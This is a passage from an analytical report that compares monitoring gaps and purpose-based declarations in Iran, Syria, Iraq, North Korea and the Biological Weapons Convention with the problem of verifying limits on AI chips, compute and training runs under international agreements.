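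These examples are convincing when inspectors can check a fact without learning the secret. Counting the warheads on a missile does not reveal how they work. Similarly, AI inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers and check which cables left a building without learning much about anybody's models. The boundary taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose resemble the arrangement at Votkinsk, but they would monitor data instead of trucks. If the agreement limits what chips compute, however, inspectors would need evidence about the very computations that developers want to keep secret. Baker's optimism therefore depends on technical checks that preserve confidentiality, most of which are not ready.

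Baker also draws mainly on agreements that governments did reach. These show that governments can overcome the fear of spying, but not how often they do. Coe and Vaynman want to explain the agreements that never happened, such as the full test ban that failed in 1963, so the two arguments are compatible. Overcoming the fear also took time. The Soviet Union, fearing espionage, rejected inspections in the arms talks that ended in 1972 and accepted them only in the INF Treaty of 1987.

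Baker concludes that governments should begin with a limited system and give it the authority to grow. IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors at first, then all declared plants, then undeclared work. The agency could make some changes by majority vote, such as using new equipment on inspections, and these spread quickly. Changes that each state had to ratify, such as the Additional Protocol, took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. An AI treaty could avoid some of this delay by letting its governing body vote to widen inspectors' access.

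Governments may resist giving an AI body that much freedom. The negotiators of the first comprehensive agreements worried that flexible rules could also be used to weaken inspections, and the dispute over the state-level concept showed how suspicious states become when an agency's staff use their discretion. A vote to widen access would probably need the support of both the United States and China, so either could block it. Voting would still be quicker than waiting for every member to ratify a new protocol.

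## When monitoring is interrupted

A state can withdraw access it has already granted. Since 1998, inspectors have had to leave Iraq, Iran and North Korea (twice), and the United States and Russia have stopped inspecting each other's nuclear forces. Iraq is the only one of these cases so far in which inspectors have returned and worked out what happened in their absence.

### What seals, cameras and visits record

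Continuity of knowledge is the IAEA's term for an unbroken record of where monitored items are. The record starts from a baseline quantity that inspectors have counted or measured themselves. They then close each container with a numbered seal that nobody can open without leaving a sign, and point cameras at the places an item would have to pass if someone moved it. On the next visit they check the seals, review the pictures and compare both with the operator's records. If everything agrees, the original measurement is still valid.

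Monitoring equipment needs regular servicing, which inspectors in Iran did every three months. According to IranWire, about a third of the IAEA's cameras worldwide were connected to its headquarters in Vienna. The others presumably stored their images until an inspector collected them.

After a gap in monitoring, inspectors can count the equipment at a site again, but the count misses anything that is no longer there. Suppose a workshop can make 100 centrifuge rotors a month and the cameras are off for ten months (the figures are invented). The owner declares 600 new rotors, and inspectors find all 600. The workshop could have made 1,000, so there might be 400 more somewhere else. Each further month without cameras could increase that number by as many as 100.

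### Iran's centrifuge workshops, 2021 to 2025

Iran accepted unusually thorough monitoring under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), its 2015 agreement with six major powers. Iran applied the Additional Protocol and let the IAEA monitor activities that safeguards do not normally cover, such as the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments.

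On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring, including transparency measures the IAEA had listed for centrifuge parts, enrichment and uranium ore concentrate. Inspectors have made no complementary access visits in Iran since then.

Two days earlier, the two sides had agreed that the agency's instruments would temporarily keep recording but the data would stay in Iran. The Arms Control Association reported that Iran would hand the data over in return for sanctions relief and erase them if the sanctions were still in place after three months. In May the two sides extended the arrangement to 24 June. The day after it expired, the IAEA told the Board in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) that Iran had not answered a letter asking whether recording would continue. The recording continued for almost another year.

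By then the monitoring record was already incomplete. In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the cameras and destroyed data. Iran let the agency install replacements in December, but inspectors could not be sure whether the workshop had made anything in the meantime.

On 8 June 2022, Iran asked the agency to remove the JCPOA equipment. Over the next three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras, an instrument that continuously measured enrichment at Natanz, and a flow meter at a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. About 40 cameras stayed because Iran's basic safeguards agreement required them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Inspectors could therefore still follow uranium enrichment but no longer centrifuge production.

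The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was put back within three to four weeks, but it wasn't. In November 2022 the IAEA said that to rebuild the record, inspectors would have to confirm that nearly 16 months of stored recordings were intact and complete, compare them with Iran's declarations, obtain all the related production records, and check those records by other means, including visits under the Additional Protocol. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), an American research group, called the video review alone an enormous task. For the months without cameras, inspectors would have nothing to compare the declarations with. The agency could eventually set a new baseline, but it could not rule out that Iran's activity during the gap had been very different from what it had seen before.

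By May 2025 the IAEA had reported that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, their main components, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Diplomats still expected any new deal to begin with a fresh baseline, according to The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025), but some gaps had lasted too long to fill completely.

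### Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes

The record of Iran's enriched uranium was in much better order until June 2025. Inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June and at Natanz on 11 June. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate on undeclared material in the past, and Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

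The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this material, and they estimated the other 8 kg from how the plants had been running. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

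On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer from a safeguarded plant. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, so a check was overdue by the end of July.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and inspectors began to return to undamaged sites. Iran terminated the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium. By the end of February 2026, the IAEA had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The thirteenth was a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the plants that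 the attacks had hit.

Satellite images partly made up for the missing visits. In February 2026 they showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to inspect the stock. Iran answered that the tunnels had come under illegal attack and that normal safeguards were "untenable".

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and inspections stopped. Inspectors returned in June, but only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, the number of its centrifuges or whether enrichment had stopped. In September the EU told the Board that the agency had made no inspections in the next reporting period.

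The latest report to the Board, dated 13 November 2026, is confidential, but journalists have seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of the 60 per cent uranium was in the tunnels. The agency has not checked any of this material for 17 months.

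Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran is also worried about confidentiality, since the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA replies that a state cannot make safeguards conditional on the removal of threats. The agency seems to be legally right, but Iran's argument has some merit, because an accurate declaration could show an attacker where to aim.

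The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had established how much uranium Iran had. The uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In September 2025 the IAEA considered the older gap in its centrifuge records beyond repair, but said the loss of knowledge about the uranium "urgently needs to be addressed".

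If Iran opened the tunnels and inspectors found all 440.9 kg of uranium, they would have accounted for the stockpile, however long the gap in monitoring had been. A shortfall would be hard to interpret, because the bombing may have buried or spilled some of the material. Even a perfect count of the uranium would not show how many centrifuges Iran has. When the cameras came down, Grossi warned that Iran could make new centrifuges and move them to unknown locations, as USIP's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* recounts.

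### North Korea, Iraq and New START

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors lived near the site, and their seals and cameras covered the reactor, the reprocessing plant and about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It later said it had finished reprocessing the rods by the end of June 2003, and it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

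The monitoring did give a warning, since the agency knew within days that the freeze was over and how much fuel was involved. But nobody acted on it in time, and once North Korea had dissolved the rods, inspectors could no longer recount them. Inspectors returned in July 2007 for a new shutdown. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records, but talks on how to check them failed, partly over whether inspectors could take samples. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge hall that it said it had built since the expulsion.

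Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not resume their search until November 2002. Despite the gap of almost four years, the IAEA needed only about a hundred days to find, correctly, that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. It could draw on records from seven years of searches, and it had destroyed or removed the main equipment before it left. Iraq would also have needed years, and a lot of imported equipment, to build a new enrichment plant.

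New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year. Both countries stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic, not cheating. When the United States wanted to resume in August 2022, Russia refused. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the regular exchange of data ended soon afterwards. The treaty expired in February 2026 after almost six years without an inspection, and Mayhew and colleagues point out that nothing has replaced it.

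The United States could still count Russia's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The American government later said it could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit, although it did not think Russia had gone far above it. Both countries had spare warheads in storage and could load them onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles.

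| What inspectors lost track of | Baseline before the gap | How fast it could change | Rebuilding the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1998–2002 | Thorough, after seven years of searches | Over years | About a hundred days |
| North Korea's spent fuel, from December 2002 | A full count of the rods | Within about six months | Never achieved |
| Russian deployed warheads, from March 2020 | Detailed, with declarations until 2022 | Within months | Never attempted |
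| Iran's centrifuges, from February 2021 | Good | Every month, as workshops kept producing | Impossible, according to the IAEA |
| Iran's 60 per cent uranium, from June 2025 | Nearly complete | Within hours, by road | Not begun after 17 months |

The gap in Iraq's inspections was longer than the one in which North Korea reprocessed its fuel, but it did far less damage. This suggests that the length of an interruption matters less than how much can change during it. A good baseline is not enough on its own, since inspectors had one in every case. Iraq is a favourable example, though, because it readmitted inspectors under the threat of invasion and had no revived programme for them to find. Five cases are also too few to establish a firm rule.

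### Recounting AI chips

AI proposals similarly depend on continuity of knowledge. Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, either through owners' reports and visits or by monitoring the factories, and then track them with security cameras or location checks built into the chips. If this tracking failed, inspectors could return to the declared data centres and recount the chips. If they found 9,950 at a site that should have 10,000, they could use the serial numbers to identify the missing 50 and ask about them.

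A complete recount would show that no registered chips were missing on the day of the visit, but it would not cover chips made during the interruption. If monitoring also lapsed at the chip factories, inspectors would have to reconstruct months of production from the manufacturer's own records, as they do with Iran's centrifuge workshops. An inspectorate that could keep only part of its monitoring going in a crisis should therefore probably prioritize the factories.

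### Past computations and copied models

Work that the chips did during a gap would be much harder to reconstruct. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, a site with N of them needs

time = C ÷ (N × 10¹⁵) seconds

to complete a run of C operations. The table applies this to three of the ceilings on training in published proposals. The last row is the size of Colossus 2.

| H100-equivalents at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
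|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,100,000 | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 11 days |

These times are rough, and large runs would take somewhat longer because coordination and faults slow them down. Even so, the gap of three to four weeks that the IAEA thought it could bridge in Iran would be far too long under a low ceiling. In four weeks, 100,000 chips could perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for 24 runs at the ceiling of 10²⁵ that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, but only about a quarter of a run at 10²⁷. An agreement with a high ceiling could therefore tolerate interruptions of weeks at all but the largest sites, but even a few days would be hard to tolerate under a low ceiling.

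A 30-day interruption at a site with 10,000 chips would also leave 7.2 million chip-hours of computing unverified. The owner could later declare what the chips had done, but inspectors who re-ran samples of the declared work would not detect a job the owner had left out.

Iran's temporary arrangement suggests a partial remedy, which is to keep instruments recording while the two governments argue and store the data under seal in the inspected country. For AI, the equivalent might be certificates signed and numbered by the chips, or hashes of the traffic crossing a data centre's boundary. If inspectors kept receiving these throughout the dispute, the owner could not later rewrite the record without being detected. But the owner could still delete the underlying data, as Iran threatened to do, or have the instruments removed.

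Limits that keep working without inspectors could be more useful than records. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor next to each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Iran could end the monitoring of its workshops with a letter, but a government that removed these processors might lose the chips too. But nobody has shown that such an enclosure would withstand tampering by a capable state.

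A complete record of an AI model's copies is the hardest thing to recover after monitoring is interrupted. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring how a model is used requires knowing about every running copy, and they suggest using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that building closely. After an interruption, inspectors might find the building intact and the model still there, but they could not tell whether it had been copied. Finding all of Iran's uranium would show that none of it was elsewhere, but finding a model does not rule out copies elsewhere, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors could therefore never again be sure that they were monitoring every copy.

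People's testimony might fill some of these gaps. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims, and an engineer may remember a training run that left no trustworthy record. Interviews helped inspectors reconstruct Iraq's programme in the 1990s, but Iraq had to make its scientists available. A government that had just expelled inspectors would be unlikely to do the same.

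An agreement could instead require owners to switch their chips off whenever monitoring stopped. Satellites might provide a rough check that large sites had shut down, much as the IAEA used satellite images to judge that Iran's heavy water plant was not operating after the 2025 strikes. A shutdown rule would prevent undeclared work and give owners a strong reason to get monitoring restored. It would also be very expensive for honest companies if monitoring stopped because of a pandemic, a war or a broken camera. A government already leaving the agreement would have little reason to obey the rule.

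## Chemical and biological inspections: incomplete declarations and dual-use plants

Inspectors can monitor a building continuously and still not know what it is for. A pesticide factory can have much the same dual-use equipment as a nerve agent factory, and vaccine plants and biological weapons plants both grow microbes. AI chips are also dual-use, whereas large enrichment plants have few uses, so in this respect chemical and biological inspections are a closer precedent for AI than nuclear ones.

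### Weapons defined by their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, applies a similar test to microbes and toxins. A fixed list of banned substances would have missed new weapons or outlawed ordinary industry.

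Chlorine is difficult for inspectors because whether it counts as a chemical weapon depends on its intended use. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, and armies have used it as a weapon since the First World War. In 2020 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) told Syria to declare its remaining weapons, including any "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". An inspector who finds a chlorine cylinder can identify the gas in minutes, but identifying it doesn't show what the government meant to do with it.

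Inspectors can measure quantities, though, and compare them with the declared purpose. A town's waterworks needs a certain amount of chlorine, and a stock many times larger needs explaining.

### Syria's declaration, 2013 to 2024

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It joined under pressure from Russia and the United States and to avoid air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships took most of them out of the country in 2014. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other states have destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria, and that inspectors verified the destruction of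 all 27 declared production facilities.

Despite the civil war, the operation dealt with what Syria had declared. But OPCW inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete. They compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and when something did not match, Syria often changed its account. By 2021 it had amended the declaration 17 times. The inspectors listed 26 outstanding issues from 2014 onwards and had resolved only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

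Chemical attacks continued after Syria's declared stockpile was gone. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The OPCW later attributed three attacks in March 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018 to the Syrian air force. Syria had either kept some sarin or made more, without declaring it.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites that had produced and stored the weapons used in the March 2017 attacks, declare everything it still had and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights in the organisation, including its vote.

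The OPCW avoided the mistake the IAEA had made in Iraq by never endorsing Syria's declaration, and it reported the gaps every month for more than a decade. But it could not find the missing weapons without the government's help. Russia accused the OPCW of keeping the case open for political reasons, and a sceptic could point out that an unresolved issue is not proof of a hidden weapon. Until 2024 the available evidence could not settle that argument.

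### What inspectors found after Assad

Two months after Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, went to Damascus and spoke of a reset after "eleven years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others.

Inspectors began visiting these locations in March 2025. By May 2026 they had been to more than 20, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. At that pace, 100 locations would take nearly six years. Samples from deteriorated, buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and further samples from the same barrels contained a second one. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location already reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors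 left for several weeks in March 2026 when regional security worsened.

Their most important discovery came in May 2026, when they found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared locations in the north and centre of the country. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had long since compromised itself and that the finds needed careful verification.

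Syria amended its declaration again in June, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty chemical munitions and a chemical used in making nerve agents. The new government had a motive to blame its predecessor, and it gained from cooperating, since the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). But inspectors could check the declaration themselves. In August they found that stored munitions matched it and watched the destruction of 42 bombs. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In November, the Syrian state news agency reported the destruction of a first missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*,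 2026).

Even a willing government may be unable to complete the record. Syria's foreign minister said in October that it had handed over more than 100,000 documents, but that mines, damaged sites and records hidden or destroyed by the old government were holding up the work (Xinhua, *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي*, 2026). The OPCW may also have to pause destruction in Syria because it lacks a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid in full (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). The American delegate had told the Security Council in September that a trust fund covered the expected cost of the Syrian missions through 2027. Earmarked money evidently does not protect an inspectorate when its ordinary budget falls short.

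### Iraq and the growth media

For four years after the Gulf War, Iraq denied ever having produced biological weapons. Resolution 687 had assigned chemical, biological and missile inspections to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). In 1991 Iraq told UNSCOM that it had done only a little defensive research. That year inspectors visited Al Hakam, a remote, heavily guarded desert site that Iraq described as an animal feed plant. The equipment could be used to make either animal feed or weapons, so examining it could not disprove Iraq's story.

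UNSCOM made progress by following leads from governments and asking foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq. It learned of large orders for growth media, the nutrients used to grow microbes. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988 alone. It said the media were for diagnostic tests in hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. That year's imports would have lasted them almost two centuries, and growth media keep for only a few years. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes, which it said the health ministry had sent to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991.

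UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had probably used the missing media to make biological agents. Inspectors had found no biological weapons. They applied the treaty's test and inferred this from the quantity of media, which did not fit the declared purpose.

A mismatch between quantity and purpose is rarely so extreme, and a weaker one proves much less. In an invented example, one plant in 1,000 makes weapons. All 1,000 have suitable equipment, so finding that equipment leaves the odds for any one plant at 1 to 999. Suppose that 80 per cent of weapons plants and 1 per cent of honest plants show a suspicious purchase. The new odds are

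odds after the evidence = odds before × (0.80 ÷ 0.01).

This gives odds of about 0.08 to 1, or a probability of 7 per cent, so a plant with a suspicious purchase is still very likely to be legitimate. A second clue of equal strength would raise the probability to 86 per cent if it were independent of the first. UNSCOM started with much higher odds than 1 to 999, because Iraq had already lied about its nuclear programme and had used chemical weapons in the 1980s.

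On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq, apparently afraid of what he would reveal, then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them. It led inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of documents about its weapons programmes, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Al Hakam turned out to be the main biological weapons factory, and UNSCOM had it demolished in 1996.

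UNSCOM had already inferred that the programme existed, and Iraq had admitted production five weeks before Kamel defected, though accounts of the case often credit him with exposing the programme. His defection revealed the weapons themselves and gave inspectors a huge written record against which to test later claims.

Kamel also told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the Gulf War. Inspectors could not confirm this, because Iraq had destroyed much of the material in secret and kept poor records. They still had not accounted for the missing growth media when the United States and its allies invaded in 2003. American investigators concluded the following year that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991. Iraq therefore probably had no hidden stocks in 2003, although its accounts were still incomplete. An incomplete declaration can hide a weapons programme, as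 Iraq's did until 1995, but it can also prevent a government from proving that it has given one up.

### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official texts, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect.

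Much of the Soviet biological weapons programme took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Some of them did, which gave the weapons work a lawful explanation. The whole programme, including its military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people.

Outsiders got their best early clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, where the army had a biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the laboratory, but some respected Western scientists found the official explanation plausible, and nobody had the right to go and check. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the army was responsible. A team of American and Russian scientists then showed that most of the victims had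 been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the Soviet programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), which compares five security agreements and draws lessons for AI, attributes the failure to detect the programme to the BWC's lack of verification and reliance on self-reporting. This is surely right about the treaty, but inspections might not have been enough. UNSCOM had far greater powers in Iraq than any voluntary treaty would provide, and it still took four years to get Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme.

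Visits between the former rivals were no more conclusive. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let each other's experts into biological sites. Russian visitors toured American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer in 1994 and reported suspicions of their own, which did not ease the industry's reluctance to accept inspections. The visits soon stopped, partly because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

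Meanwhile, BWC members were negotiating a verification protocol. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages that combined declarations of the most relevant laboratories and factories with routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put trade secrets and defensive research at risk. In December American officials proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks collapsed.

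The two American objections are compatible, because inspections could expose secrets and still miss weapons. Honest companies would have let inspectors in, while a government with a weapons programme would have left it out of its declaration or given it a civilian explanation. Supporters of the BWC protocol replied that it would make cheating riskier and more expensive. They may have been right, but neither side could test its view. American officials expected the protocol to bring the kind of exposure that worries Daley about AI, without much assurance in return.

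Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more transparency about AI if they think the risks are greater. The BWC's history is evidence against that prediction. Few governments doubt that biological weapons could be catastrophic, but states still haven't agreed on inspections 25 years after the protocol failed.

BWC members set up a working group in 2022 to look for ways to strengthen the convention, including compliance and verification. The group was still meeting on 7 December 2026, when Guterres told it that the convention has no means of verifying compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture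 and materiel. Each addition would give inspectors more lawful laboratories and companies to cover.

### Declaring what AI chips are for

A data centre's owner could declare that it uses its chips to answer customers' requests, search for new drugs or forecast the weather. As at Al Hakam, inspectors would learn very little by confirming that the equipment suits the declared purpose. They would do better to ask, as UNSCOM did, whether the quantity is plausible for that purpose.

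This would apply compute accounting to a declared purpose. If a company declares 100,000 H100-equivalents for serving customers, those chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the billing records account for only 30 million, the remaining 42 million would be enough for about 15 training runs at the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. But an honest company might have the same gap because it kept spare chips for busy periods.

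The growth media test worked because UNSCOM knew roughly how much hospitals use. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much compute an AI company's internal research uses. One company could use ten times as much compute on experiments as its rival because it was hiding a forbidden project, had more ambitious researchers or was wasteful. If declarations could list compute as "internal research", a company could explain almost any amount that way.

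An AI agreement can avoid much of this problem by applying its rules regardless of purpose. In Daley's reference case, the owner must declare every training run above the threshold, whatever the model is for. Inspectors still have the difficult task of establishing how large a run was, but they don't have to establish what anyone intended. Exemptions would make intent matter again, and governments will probably want some, for instance for medical models or defence against cyberattacks. The BWC permits defensive research, and in 1991 Iraq described its weapons programme as defensive research. If negotiators cannot avoid an exemption, they could still require the owner to declare the exempt run and let inspectors measure it.

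### Where data centres differ from chemical plants

Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider dual use a harder problem in AI than in chemistry. Sarin has no civilian use, they observe, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. They draw the contrast a little too sharply, because chlorine and many ingredients of chemical weapons do have civilian uses. But chemical inspectors can at least hope to find evidence with no civilian explanation, such as a bomb built to spread nerve agent. The bombs and rockets found in May 2026 ended the argument over whether Syria's declaration was complete. A file of model weights looks much the same whatever the model can do, so AI inspectors would have to test the model, and its owner could always say that the dangerous abilities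 were unintended.

Chemical work leaves longer-lasting physical evidence than computing does. Barrels buried in Syria still held traces of chemical agents years later. A chemical plant also usually needs cleaning and new connections before it can make something else, whereas the owner of a data centre only has to load another program.

In other respects, AI inspectors could have an easier job. A state can rebuild a biological stockpile from a tiny sample because microbes multiply, but chips have to be manufactured. Unlike a chemical reactor, a computer can also record its own work automatically and in detail. If the signed records and traffic fingerprints now under development prove reliable, inspectors could check what a data centre did instead of inferring it from purchases.

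An AI inspectorate would need staff who can interpret such evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. Its procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little since then, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months. An inspector who had been away from the industry for seven years would be judging the purpose of systems several generations newer than any they had helped to build.

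## AI work that monitoring of chips would miss

Even if every government declared its large data centres and inspectors could account for all the chips in them, they could still miss AI work that doesn't need a large data centre. A researcher could find a training method that needs a tenth of the compute. A small group could improve an existing model or run a copy of one that somebody else trained, and an army could load new software into its drones.

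### How fast compute needs fall

To measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F is the number of operations in its training, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. Each generation used one training recipe, so differences within it should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) a year,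 or about six.

This estimate is very uncertain. The second LLaMA generation alone gives a factor of about four, the third alone gives about 20, and the full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. The method also assumes that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, an assumption that Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. Other estimates are a little lower. Scher and Thiergart use a factor of three, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six.

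In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to a proposal from OpenAI for shared limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

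### What happens to a fixed threshold

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will drop below a threshold of T operations after

t = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g) years.

| Compute needed today, relative to the threshold | Twofold fall a year | Threefold fall a year | Sixfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
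| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

A ceiling may also start out too high. Most of the 2026 Claude models would have been at least ten times too small to fall under the bans in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Both proposals also require licences from 10²⁵ operations, and that requirement might have covered many of these models.

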